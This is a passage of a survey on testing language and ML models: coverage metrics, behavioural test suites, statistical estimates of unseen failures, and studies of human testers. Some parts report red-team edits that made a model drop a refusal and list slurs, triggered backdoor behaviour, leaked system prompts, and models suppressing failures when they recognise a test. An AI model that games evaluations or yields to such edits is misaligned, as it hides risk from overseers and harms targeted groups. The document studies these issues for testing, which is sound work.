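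Neuron coverage is based on the idea that each neuron tends to detect a different feature, so an inactive neuron may indicate an untested rule. Pei and colleagues imagine a network that mistakes a clown's face for a car because of its red nose. But neuron coverage counts each neuron separately, so a test suite could cover the "nose" neuron with a photograph of an ordinary nose and the "red" neuron with one of a red car, without including a red nose.

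DeepXplore uses neuron coverage to generate tests. It runs an input through several networks built for the same task, then repeatedly adjusts the input to make the networks disagree and to activate neurons that were inactive. Disagreement serves as the oracle, since at least one network must be wrong. DeepXplore found thousands of failures, including a slightly darkened road image that caused a driving network to steer into the guardrail.

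Pei and colleagues also ran the tool with and without the coverage goal, using 2,000 starting images of handwritten digits in each of three experiments. The tool found 871, 789 and 734 disagreements without the goal, and 776, 680 and 658 with it. They considered the smaller sets better because the images were more diverse, and many disagreements can share one cause. However, they measured diversity by how much the pixels had changed from the starting image. Diversity on this measure rose by 7% to 30% with the goal, which does not establish that the tool had found more causes.

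The standard test set for the PDF malware detectors in the DeepXplore study activated 100% of their neurons. A tester who stopped there would have missed the inputs that DeepXplore then found by starting from 2,000 files, between 789 and 1,253 per detector, on which the detectors disagreed.

### Whether raising neuron coverage finds more faults

When a tool searches for both failures and coverage, its success may come entirely from the search for failures. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that this more likely explained the early results. Its preliminary experiments found adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err, throughout the small regions into which coverage criteria divide a network's activity. Natural inputs were very sparse there. If failures lie almost everywhere, a search aimed at failures will find them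 whether or not it reaches new regions.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested directly whether coverage tracks defects found. They took two standard algorithms for making adversarial images and added a term that pushes more neurons to activate. By varying the weight of this term, they produced 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for eight image models. They counted an image as finding a defect if it fooled the model. They then calculated the correlation between coverage and defects found for each combination of model, algorithm and four thresholds, giving 64 correlations.

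Only two of the 64 correlations were strong and positive, and both came from the same digit-recognition network under the same algorithm. Another 33 were negative. The average share of images that fooled the model fell from 65% without the extra term to 35% at its highest weight. Higher coverage also tended to make the images look less natural.

Some of that fall may occur because an algorithm that has to activate more neurons has fewer ways to fool the model. The study is therefore better evidence against using coverage as a target than against using it to compare test suites built for other reasons. Harel-Canada and colleagues write that they are warning against using neuron coverage as the objective for generating tests, not claiming that it is useless.

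Other researchers have designed finer measures. One, from 2018, divides each neuron's range of outputs into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another, called NLC and published in 2023, uses no thresholds and measures how much the outputs of a layer's neurons vary, both individually and together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, point out that NLC can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests make a neuron output +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests that give +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger suite exercises everything the smaller one did.

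To deal with this, the NLC tool ignores any test that does not raise the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. If the tests with +5 and −5 run first, all four count and the final score is 62.5. If they run last, the tool ignores them and the score is 100. In experiments, Kim and colleagues found that reordering the same tests lowered the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so it cannot be used to measure what share of a model's behaviour the tests have reached.

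Nearly all of this work concerned images. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven coverage criteria on language models ranging from BERT to the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA (2023). They added noise to texts, then compared how much coverage increased with the altered texts that a model misclassified and with those it still classified correctly. The misclassified texts added only 0.32% more coverage than the others. An input seems to raise coverage mainly because it is new, whether or not the model handles it correctly.

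The criteria were better at measuring variety. They gave higher scores to suites with more widely spread inputs in 26 of 33 configurations, and to suites with a better balance of categories in 30 of 33. Using coverage to guide test generation slightly increased the number of failing inputs, by 4.56% according to the paper's abstract and 3.35% according to its introduction. Ren and colleagues conclude that testers should weigh these small gains against the overhead of tracking so many neurons. Testers also need white-box access to calculate any of these measures, so anyone who can only send prompts to a commercial model cannot use them.

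### Removing redundant tests

Coverage may still be useful for removing redundant tests. Templates can generate thousands of sentences that a model processes in almost the same way, and running them all takes time and reveals little. In *White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage*, Sekhon, Ji and colleagues (2022) designed a measure called MNCOVER to shrink the test suites that CheckList produces.

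MNCOVER tracks two kinds of internal values: the numbers that represent each word at each layer, and the attention weights, which determine how much each word influences the representation of another. In BERT there are about 1.3 million of the first kind and 2.4 million of the second. The method divides the range of each value, as observed on training data, into bins. To avoid counting irrelevant activity, Sekhon and colleagues insert an extra layer that can blank out words and pairs of words. They train only this layer, so that it preserves the model's predictions while keeping as few words and pairs as possible. Whatever remains counts as important. The measure is then

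MNCOVER = (*W* + λ*A*) / (*W*ₐₗₗ + λ*A*ₐₗₗ)

where *W* and *A* are the numbers of word bins and attention bins that the tests reach through important words and pairs, *W*ₐₗₗ and *A*ₐₗₗ are the total numbers of bins, and λ sets the relative weight of attention.

The filter adds tests one at a time and discards any that does not raise the score. In one example, it kept "We like this food." and discarded "I liked the cabin crew." and "I liked this aircraft.", which activated the same attention bins as the first sentence. It also kept "The customer service was exceptional".

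Sekhon and colleagues applied the filter to 23 kinds of sentiment test for BERT, with 1,500 tests of each kind. It removed an average of 64% of the tests, and they report that the failure rate among the rest was 13.78 percentage points higher. That figure uses the best of ten coverage thresholds for each kind of test, which a tester would not know in advance. The average rise across all ten thresholds was 1.55 points, and on that measure the failure rate fell for 10 of the 23 kinds. It rose from 5.14% to 16.86% for tests of changed names, but fell from 85.20% to 77.16% for one kind of question-and-answer test.

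A random third of a suite would on average fail at the same rate as the whole, so the filter did slightly better than random deletion. But if a filter removes 64% of the tests and hardly changes the failure rate, it must remove well over half of the failing tests. This does no harm if the removed failures repeat ones that remain in the suite. Checking this requires knowing which failures belong to the same failure mode, which can't be determined from the coverage score or the failure rate. The masks contributed little, since the same method without them removed 63% of the tests and raised the average failure rate by 1.10 points.

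### Counting functions and documented claims

Testers without white-box access can instead count the capabilities or functions that a suite tests. HateCheck, the suite for hate-speech classifiers, covers 29 functions in 11 classes. For one function in the negation class, the suite checks that a classifier does not flag sentences of the form "No [group] deserves to die." Its designers chose the functions after interviewing 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate.

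A test suite can cover every function on its list and still miss most of what matters, because nobody has a complete list. HateCheck's cases name seven protected groups, so they don't directly test for abuse of any other group. CheckList's sentiment suite checks whether changing a person's name alters the result, but has no such test for names of organisations. Adding a function gives testers another chance to find faults, but they can't tell from the number of functions how many are missing.

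Testers can take a list of claims from the documents that developers publish about their own models, instead of writing the list themselves. Moshood and colleagues' method, LEST, treats each safety claim in a system card as a specification. They extracted 178 candidate statements from the cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and three researchers agreed that 56 were safety claims. They judged that prompts could test 29 of these. Most of the other 27 described internal behaviour or evaluations that outsiders could not repeat.

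They then took 97 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, an existing benchmark, and asked which claims each request tested. A request counted as testing a claim only if at least two of the three researchers agreed that the model's response would be evidence about that claim. Sharing a topic, such as self-harm, was not enough. By this standard the benchmark covered 17 of the 29 testable claims, or 58.6%. A developer could report excellent results on these requests and have no evidence about the other 12 claims.

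Complying with a harmful request would contradict only 11 of the 29 claims. The benchmark covered nine of these: all eight about Claude Opus 4.8, but only one of the three about GPT-5.5. These figures depend on difficult judgements. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the researchers' agreement scores were 0.637 for matching requests to claims and 0.457 for deciding whether a refusal was the right expectation.

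LEST also edited the requests in seven ways. People confirmed 19 cases in which a model switched from refusing to complying after an edit. Eight followed a paraphrase, four a substitution of similar words, three a switch to a different identity group, three an added adjective or adverb, and one a deletion. None followed a change between first and third person. In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 refused to list slurs against Black people but listed slurs against Asian Americans when the researchers changed the group and the wording. It did the same in all four repeats.

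Many of the study's false alarms came from edits that removed a request's harmful intent, although such edits were uncommon overall. In a sample of 150 edited requests, 89.3% kept the intent, but only 28.2% of the cases flagged by the automatic classifiers did. A model is more likely to answer a request that has become harmless, so broken tests are more common among apparent failures than among tests overall.

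The confirmed failures contradicted six of the nine claims that the benchmark covered. Adding the edited requests had not changed the coverage figure, because a claim counts as covered once it has one relevant request. Claim coverage is therefore useful for finding untested claims, but a covered claim may have had very little testing. The study did not compare suites with different levels of claim coverage, so it does not show whether a suite with higher coverage would have found more faults.

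### When developers train on the tests

Developers often respond to a failed test by fine-tuning the model on similar examples. The pass rate then rises, but the model may have learned a pattern in the tests rather than the capability they are meant to measure. To distinguish these possibilities, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HateCheck*, trained BERT on part of the HateCheck suite and tested it on held-out parts.

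In one set of experiments, they withheld all the cases for one function, trained the model on cases from the other 28, and repeated this for each function. In another, they withheld a whole class at a time, so that a model tested on negation had trained on no negation cases from the suite. Accuracy improved on withheld functions but fell on withheld classes, though not by a statistically significant amount. The model also became significantly worse at classifying real tweets. For one tweet containing a homophobic slur, the probability it assigned to the correct label, "hateful", dropped from 97.85% to 0.19%.

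Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, extended the experiment to CheckList's suites for sentiment, for recognising that two questions mean the same thing, and for reading comprehension. Their score is the harmonic mean of the pass rate and the accuracy on ordinary data:

*G* = 2 × pass rate × accuracy / (pass rate + accuracy)

A model scores well only if it does well on both. The table gives the scores for BERT models trained first on ordinary data and then on a mixture of ordinary data and tests.

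| Task | Before training on tests | New cases of functions in training | Withheld functions | Withheld classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 72.94 | 93.92 | 90.04 | 80.35 |
| Matching questions | 74.70 | 94.25 | 79.16 | 75.89 |
| Reading comprehension | 67.58 | 89.82 | 68.17 | 63.54 |

In reading comprehension, nearly all of the improvement disappeared when the tests came from a function outside the training set. The pass rate alone, calculated back from *G*, rose from about 56% to 97% on functions the model had trained on, but was about 51% on withheld classes. A developer who checked only new cases of the same functions would have seen a large improvement.

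Sentiment is an exception, since training on some classes raised the score on others by more than seven points. Of 24 combinations of training procedure and method, 20 significantly improved scores on withheld classes for sentiment, seven did for matching questions and none did for reading comprehension. Training on tests can therefore teach a model something general, but we cannot tell when it has from the pass rate on the functions used in training.

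One pair of functions shows how a model can learn the template. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and "Is Sophia dating Natalie?" mean the same thing, but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" and "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?" do not. The templates are almost identical, but the right answers are opposite. A model trained on only one of these functions can learn to give that function's answer whenever two names change places. It will then pass every new test of that function and fail every test of the other.

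Some models learned even simpler shortcuts for passing tests. Luz de Araujo and Roth fine-tuned a sentiment model only on invariance and directional tests, most of which a model can pass by always giving the same answer. It then labelled 95.18% of film-review sentences negative, though fewer than half were negative. A reading-comprehension model trained on the full suite, without ordinary data mixed in, scored near-perfectly on the suite's labelled tests, but its exact-match accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 84.58% to 3.82%. Mixing in ordinary data prevented most of this damage.

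Luz de Araujo and Roth advise against training on behavioural tests with the methods they studied. All their experiments used versions of BERT, and the effects may differ in size for larger models with more varied training, which may generalise better. Developers of other models can still use the same design, keeping whole classes of tests out of training to check whether a repair taught the model a capability. Those classes still come from a list that somebody wrote, so they are only a proxy for the functions that nobody has thought to test.

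## Estimating failures that no test has shown

A coverage figure describes only the tests already run. Statistical methods can use the results of those tests to estimate what remains unseen. Ecologists use such methods to estimate how many species a survey has missed, and software testers have borrowed their formulas. Newer methods forecast how often a failure that testers already have in mind will occur in use, even if it never occurred in testing.

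### The Good-Turing estimate

Suppose a tester draws 2,000 conversations at random from a chatbot's real use and sorts the failures in them into failure modes. Some modes appear dozens of times, but 14 appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next conversation will show a new failure mode is

(failure modes seen exactly once) / (conversations examined) = 14 / 2,000 = 0.7%

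I. J. Good published the formula in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, interprets it as leaving out one observation at a time. Here, that means setting aside each conversation in turn and checking whether its failure mode appears among the other 1,999. If it does not, the failure mode would be new to someone who had read only the rest. This is true of exactly the 14 conversations whose modes appeared once, since conversations without a failure count as a single, very common kind.

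At 100 million conversations a day, 0.7% is about 700,000 with failures of a kind the tester has not seen. The estimate does not identify those failures, count the modes they belong to or measure the harm they do.

The estimate can also be some way from the true figure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that McAllester and Ortiz proved in 2003. Under it, an estimate from 2,000 samples has at least a 95% probability of being within 11.4 percentage points of the true figure, which could therefore be 12% here. The guarantee has to hold for every possible mix of failure modes, so the typical error is much smaller. If we treat the number of times each mode appears as a Poisson count, the standard error here is 0.2 percentage points or somewhat more.

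### Species of program behaviour

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the formula to fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program on millions of automatically generated inputs to look for crashes. In one example, a fuzzer called AFL tested libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads image files, and each path through the code counted as a species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had found 4,944 paths and no crashes. Of these paths, 447 had come up only once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, only 95 paths had come up once, and the estimate was 0.8 in a million.

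A crash would count as a new species, so the Good-Turing estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input crashes the program. If the inputs were independent, the rule of three would give a tighter limit of about 5 in 100 million after 12 hours. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful as a measure of how much the fuzzer has left to explore.

A related formula, Chao1, estimates the total number of species. When the sample is large, it adds *f*₁²/(2*f*₂) to the number already found, where *f*₁ is the number of species seen once and *f*₂ the number seen twice. At 12 hours, 70 of AFL's paths had been seen twice, which gives an estimated total of about 6,370. After a week, AFL had found 5,392 paths and the estimate had fallen to 5,408, so the early estimate was probably about 18% too high.

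AFL creates new inputs by altering earlier ones that triggered new program behaviour, so its inputs are not independent draws. Between the 10th and 15th minutes, the share of the program's statements that AFL had run rose from 70.5% to 83.3%, whereas Böhme's extrapolation predicted 71.7%. Böhme also notes that the statistical claims hold only for inputs that AFL can generate from its starting files.

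A fuzzer's estimate therefore does not show how often users will meet a bug. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, propose estimating this by applying the formula to reports from beta testers, who are a sample of users. They call the result a conservative upper bound, but it exceeds the true value only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects, with 25 reports per sample, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true value 27.7%, but the estimate was below the true value in 47% of samples. All their checks used simulated data.

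### Counting the failure modes of language models

Researchers have applied similar estimates to language models, though mostly to quantities other than failures. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) estimates how much knowledge a model has beyond what its answers have shown, for example how many more theorems it has learned. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) estimates how many new meanings would appear if a model answered the same question again.

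*The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) argues that new failure modes can appear without limit across all possible tasks and tools, so applying the formula to failures makes sense only for a fixed, stated mix of inputs. The choice of mix can matter a great deal. *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks* (2026) compares two test generators on the same two data-analysis agents. One generated ordinary analytical questions and found errors in database queries and missing steps. The other generated attacks and found leaks of system prompts and storage paths. Together they found eight types of new failure, with no overlap, and four of the eight appeared only once. A Good-Turing estimate based on either generator's results would not have covered the failures the other found.

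The formula also requires someone to sort failures into modes, and the estimate depends on how finely they do it. If a tester puts all the failures in one mode, the estimate drops to zero once there are two failures. If the tester treats every failing conversation as its own mode, the estimate equals the overall failure rate.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 3,211 failed runs by teams of AI agents into 11 categories and 26 narrower labels. Random samples of 50 runs contained all 11 categories but on average only 80.8% of the labels, and even samples of 2,000 contained only 99.2%. After 50 runs, a tester using only the categories would have thought the search complete, although further runs would have revealed new labels. The percentages count only labels that occur somewhere in the 3,211 runs, so they must reach 100% once every run is included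 and cannot show how many labels the whole collection lacks.

Judges may also sort the same failures differently. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, had Claude Sonnet 5 classify 1,546 wrong answers to mathematics problems. Half showed evidence of more than one category. One category was "compositional collapse", in which a model notices a necessary part of the problem and then drops or misuses it. Its share of the failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%, depending only on the order in which the software checked the categories. Claude's agreement score with native speakers of the languages involved was 0.932 on whether an answer was right, but 0.093, barely better than chance, on whether the failure was a collapse. Much of the disagreement came from the instructions. When Beesetty gave Claude the human raters' instructions, its agreement with a second group of raters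 rose from 0.147 to 0.636. Consistent sorting therefore seems achievable, but a tester has to check for it before counting the failure modes that appeared once.

### Forecasting a known failure at larger scale

A developer may find that none of 1,000 test prompts produces a specific failure, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon, and still want to know whether it will occur among millions of requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each prompt by measuring its elicitation probability, the probability *p* that the model's output shows the failure. A prompt that usually gets a refusal might have a *p* of one in 10,000. Most of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest values, so the method forecasts how high those values will be.

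They convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that the largest values from many different distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel pattern. If ψₙ is the score that one prompt in *n* exceeds, then for large *n*

ln(1/*n*) = *a*ψₙ + *b*

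with a negative slope *a*. They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test set, then solve for a larger *n*:

ψₙ = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, and *p*ₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ))

In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. Suppose the highest probability is 10⁻⁶ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a factor of 1.5, so the forecast for 10,000 prompts is 10^(−4/1.5), or about 1 in 460, and the forecast for 100,000 is about 1 in 60.

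Jones and colleagues tested this on requests about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with results on 10,000 to 90,000 others, or up to 500,000 when they drew prompts repeatedly. They also tested whether system prompts would lead a model to choose multiple-choice answers such as seeking power. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten. The log-normal method, a simpler alternative, fits a curve to all the scores instead of the highest ten.

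| Forecast | Gumbel method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a specific harmful output | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold that almost none had crossed in testing | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, forecast from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of choosing a misaligned option | 0.06 | 0.12 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. 72% of these forecasts came within a factor of ten, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the rest were off by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Larger test sets reduced the error, and with 1,000 prompts it averaged between 1.2 and 1.5 powers of ten. This is often accurate enough to distinguish a negligible risk from a serious one, but not to give a precise failure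 rate.

The longest extrapolations covered about three powers of ten, whereas going from 1,000 test prompts to 100 million uses would cover five. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend that far, but they lacked the resources to check. Their test and deployment prompts also came from the same generator, so the errors in the table do not reflect differences between testing and use, such as those introduced by attackers who adapt their prompts. And if a model misbehaves only on inputs with a secret string, like the triggers discussed earlier, the probability of misbehaviour may be close to zero on every ordinary test prompt, leaving no trend to extrapolate.

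Measuring the probabilities directly takes many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its single most probable answer, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful one. After 10,000 samples, 74.0% had produced at least one. To need fewer samples, the researchers altered the model's internal activity so that harmful answers became common, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it relative to the altered one. This matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, but it requires access to the model's internals. They also found that harmless-looking rewrites of a request could change the probability by several powers of ten, so a measurement on one wording does not reliably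 predict the probability for another.

### Reaching rare failures in stages

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate rare failures without white-box access. Their method, RARETRAP, needs a numerical measure of severity, and they used the length of the response and how repetitive it was. The target for length was 20,000 tokens or more, which wastes money and computing time. RARETRAP works as follows:

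1. Draw 1,000 random prompts, run the model on them and measure the severity of each response.
2. Keep the 100 prompts with the most severe responses. The lowest severity among them becomes a threshold.
3. Make small random changes to these prompts, keeping a changed prompt only if its response still reaches the threshold, until there are 1,000 again. A sampling rule keeps the prompts in the proportions in which the original distribution would produce them.
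4. Repeat until at least a tenth of the current set reaches the target.

Each threshold reduces the probability by a factor of ten, so after *k* thresholds the estimate is 0.1ᵏ times the share of the final set that reaches the target. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. In the final set, 33.5% of responses reached 20,000 tokens, which gives 0.1³ × 0.335, or 0.0335%. The estimate took 3,700 responses, and the same number of ordinary draws would have contained about one response of that length.

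Each prompt starts as a list of 200 random numbers so that small changes are possible. RARETRAP turns the list into 40 tokens using a helper model's embeddings, the numbers a language model uses to represent tokens. The tokens need not make sense together. The table shows the estimated percentage of prompts that led to responses of at least 20,000 tokens. In the last column, each of the first eight models was its own helper, and Qwen2.5-0.5B was the helper for the next two.

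| Model | Helper: Qwen3-0.6B | Other helper |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5 | 99.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.0 | 35.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 9.0 | 1.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8 | 30.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.6 | 0.39 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 0.93 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.2 | 8.6 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3 | – |
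| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.034 | – |

All ten open-weight models also produced extremely repetitive responses, at rates from 0.04% to 100%. In nearly every overlong GPT-5.4 response, hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance, so the user would have received no text. The figure for Claude partly reflects its provider's safety filter, which blocked 73% of the random prompts. If none of the blocked prompts could have led to a long response, the rate among the remaining prompts was about 0.12%.

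Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with direct sampling in four of these cases, running it five times in each. The average estimate fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling in all four. They limit their claims about accuracy to the range of probabilities these comparisons covered.

The arithmetic is probably correct, but the probabilities apply to a very unusual distribution of prompts. Changing the helper raised the estimate for Nemotron-Nano from 0.93% to 54.5%. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe the results as "controlled reference measures", not as rates to expect in deployment. A developer could use them to compare models on the same prompts, or to check whether a repair made long responses rarer.

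Staged sampling also depends on finding milder versions of the failure first. For example, a prompt that produces 8,000 tokens is a useful starting point in a search for one that produces 20,000. A model that behaves normally until it receives an exact trigger shows no milder versions of the failure.

### The oracle behind each estimate

All these estimates assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If it suppresses a failure whenever it recognises a test, they will be too low. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that test results may also stop being independent, because a single policy that the model adopts for tests can determine them all.

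Kaur also points out that a measured harm rate depends on the model, the prompts and the scoring rule. A stricter judge gives a higher rate for the same outputs. In the study by Angell and colleagues, the judge was a language model that scored each answer from 0 to 1, and an answer counted as harmful at 0.75 or above. With 10,000 answers per request, even a very good judge can distort the results. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would have at least one flagged answer even if none were harmful. The judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so its error rate on that model's answers was evidently lower, but the rate could differ between models.

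Cruder oracles are much less accurate. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a run of automated attacks that appeared to succeed many times. When someone read the outputs, most turned out to be refusals that quoted the forbidden phrase. Common pattern-matching scorers catch about 90% of real successes but also flag about 30% of harmless replies. If 1% of attacks succeed, only about 3% of the replies they flag are real successes.

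Even a perfectly accurate judge can apply only the definition it was given. Jones and colleagues had to know what a dangerous answer would contain in order to choose a target sentence and a keyword for each of the 19 substances. Their main tests measured the probability of that exact sentence, so a correct answer with different wording did not count. Eshra and colleagues had to decide that length and repetition were worth measuring. Neither method would have detected a model that gave short, fluent and false medical advice.

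Fuzzers have an advantage here because a tool can detect many memory errors without anyone predicting the particular bug. Language models have no equivalent signal for most of the failures that matter. The Good-Turing estimate comes closest to covering unknown failures because nobody has to list the failure modes in advance, but someone still has to recognise each failure on reading it. If a chatbot invents legal citations and the tester never checks citations, those conversations count as passes. They increase the number of conversations examined without increasing the number of failure modes seen once, so the estimated risk of an unseen failure goes down.

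## What testers find, and what they need to know beforehand

Every method described so far relies on people to choose what to test and to recognise failures. Researchers have studied how people do this, usually by giving them a model, a time limit and a testing tool, then counting the failures they find. These studies are small, but they are the most direct evidence of how much testers need to know before they start.

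### What a list of capabilities adds

Ribeiro and colleagues asked 18 people with at least intermediate experience of language processing to spend two hours testing a version of BERT that detects whether two questions mean the same thing. Only one had worked on this task before. Six people worked unaided, six received short descriptions of CheckList's capabilities, and six received the descriptions and the template software. All 18 wrote only minimum functionality tests. They rated each failure from 1 (not a bug) to 5 (no model with this bug should be in production). Notable bugs in the table are those rated 3 or higher.

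| Average per person | Unaided | List of capabilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Notable bugs found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The list alone accounts for 3.3 of the 4 extra bugs. All three groups found 0.7 to 0.8 notable bugs per capability tested, so the list probably helped mainly by getting people to test more capabilities. Testers without the list tested only vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, small changes such as typos, and occasionally who did what to whom. None of them checked whether the model could tell "before" from "after". They obviously knew the difference, but nothing had prompted them to test for it, and the model failed 98% of Ribeiro and colleagues' tests of it.

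With the template software, people produced about 40 times as many examples per test as with the list alone, but found only 0.7 more notable bugs, a difference that could be due to chance. Still, people without templates often tested the right capability but missed a bug because their examples were too similar.

The ratings were subjective, although another person who rated the same bugs gave nearly identical totals. The exact ratios are uncertain because the study had only six people per group and one model.

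Ribeiro and colleagues also held a five-hour session with the Microsoft team responsible for the commercial sentiment model. The team already tested the model on public benchmarks and its own test sets for problems such as negation and emojis, and it had repeatedly fixed bugs that customers reported. Using CheckList, the team thought of about 30 tests and had time to implement about 20. They found many bugs they hadn't known about, and they tested even negation more thoroughly than their own benchmark did. They also added capabilities to the list, such as recognising sentiment that depends on what people expect. For example, "There was no AC" is a complaint only because customers expect air conditioning.

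The session had no comparison group, and Ribeiro and colleagues did not report how many bugs the team found. The team may have found some of the bugs simply because it spent five more hours looking, with researchers helping to write the code.

A list of what to test can supply part of the knowledge that a tester lacks, but someone has to write it. CheckList could include negation and coreference because linguists had long studied both. There may be no comparable body of knowledge for a newer kind of system, such as an agent that manages a company's email.

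### Searching outward from a few tests

Testers can also start from the tests they already have and look for failures nearby. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, built a tool called AdaTest that does this with the help of a language model:

1. The tester writes or selects a few tests on one topic, such as negated praise.
2. The tool puts about seven of them into a prompt for GPT-3, which writes dozens of similar tests.
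3. The tool runs these on the model under test and ranks them by how close the model comes to failing, or how badly it fails.
4. The tester reads the top few, discards invalid ones and sorts the rest into topics. The next round starts from these.

In one session, a sentiment classifier gave "This is not good" a 0% probability of being positive. The probability rose to 28% for "I didn't think the pizza was any good", 60% for "I didn't think the Thai escargot was good" and 94% for "I didn't think the eggs were very good". The tester reached this clear failure by picking promising suggestions, without having to predict that the last sentence would cause it.

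Ribeiro and Lundberg compared AdaTest with CheckList by having ten experts test a sentiment classifier and GPT-2, an early text generator. Each task lasted eight minutes and began with four tests that the model passed. The experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. They found many failures on topics where CheckList's original suite had measured error rates of 0% to 4%. For example, the classifier correctly labelled "I really liked this place" as positive but "I really like this place" as neutral.

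Because the researchers assigned the topics, the experiment measured how quickly people find failures in an area they have been told to search. A case study offers some evidence about unsuspected failures. A team at a large software company was building a model to detect tasks in emails and meeting notes, and had already tested it with CheckList. In an hour with AdaTest, two members found failures on topics they had not considered, including one on the sentence "While we wait for the manufacturer, let's build a slide deck". They also found failures they thought they had fixed. They had checked that changing a person's name did not affect the result, but had never tried replacing the name with "I".

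The same loop can find failures that a repair introduces. Ribeiro and Lundberg fine-tuned a sentiment model to treat statements such as "I am an undocumented new hire" as neutral. The model then labelled "I oppose the Muslim ban" as neutral. Another round of testing exposed the problem, so the tester did not have to anticipate it.

### Where testers get their ideas

In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) watched six researchers use an auditing tool to test a sentiment model. All six had studied the social effects of algorithms for more than seven years. They began with weaknesses they already knew. One remembered research showing that models struggle with negation, and another asked the tool for a list of controversial topics on Reddit. They also formed hypotheses from the failures they found. When the model labelled "My best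 friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, one expert guessed that it would misjudge other sentences with a happy first half and an unhappy second half.

Rastogi and colleagues turned these strategies into five fill-in-the-blank prompts and added them to AdaTest, calling the result AdaTest++. Six employees of a technology company then used it for half an hour each. Three tested Microsoft's sentiment model for bias, and three tested a question-answering bot built on GPT-3. They found an average of 0.83 failures a minute. Earlier studies of AdaTest reported 0.6 to 2 a minute, but in a simpler setting. Because of that difference, and because this study had no control group, the results don't show whether the prompts helped.

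The study is more useful as a record of how testers choose what to try. One person noticed a child's mathematics textbook nearby, asked the bot simple arithmetic questions and found that it got some wrong. Another asked about restaurants in Seattle because they often used a search engine for such questions. The six testers created 27 topics of their own, only two of which overlapped. If most topics occur to only one tester, the next tester will probably think of new ones. The Good-Turing estimate uses the same reasoning, but three people per model are too few to produce a useful figure.

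Once testers suspected a failure, they tended to look only for evidence of it. Two who thought the bot was bad at arithmetic did not save the tests it passed. Another asked for sentences that showed bias against Mormons, but not for unbiased sentences about Mormons, so the tester could not tell whether the model was reacting to the bias or to the mention of Mormons. Testers need passing tests as well as failing ones to find the limits of a failure. The tester who asked for sentences about Mormons also suspected many more failures on the topic of religion but could not construct them: "I just don't know how to phrase it."

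### More ideas without more failures

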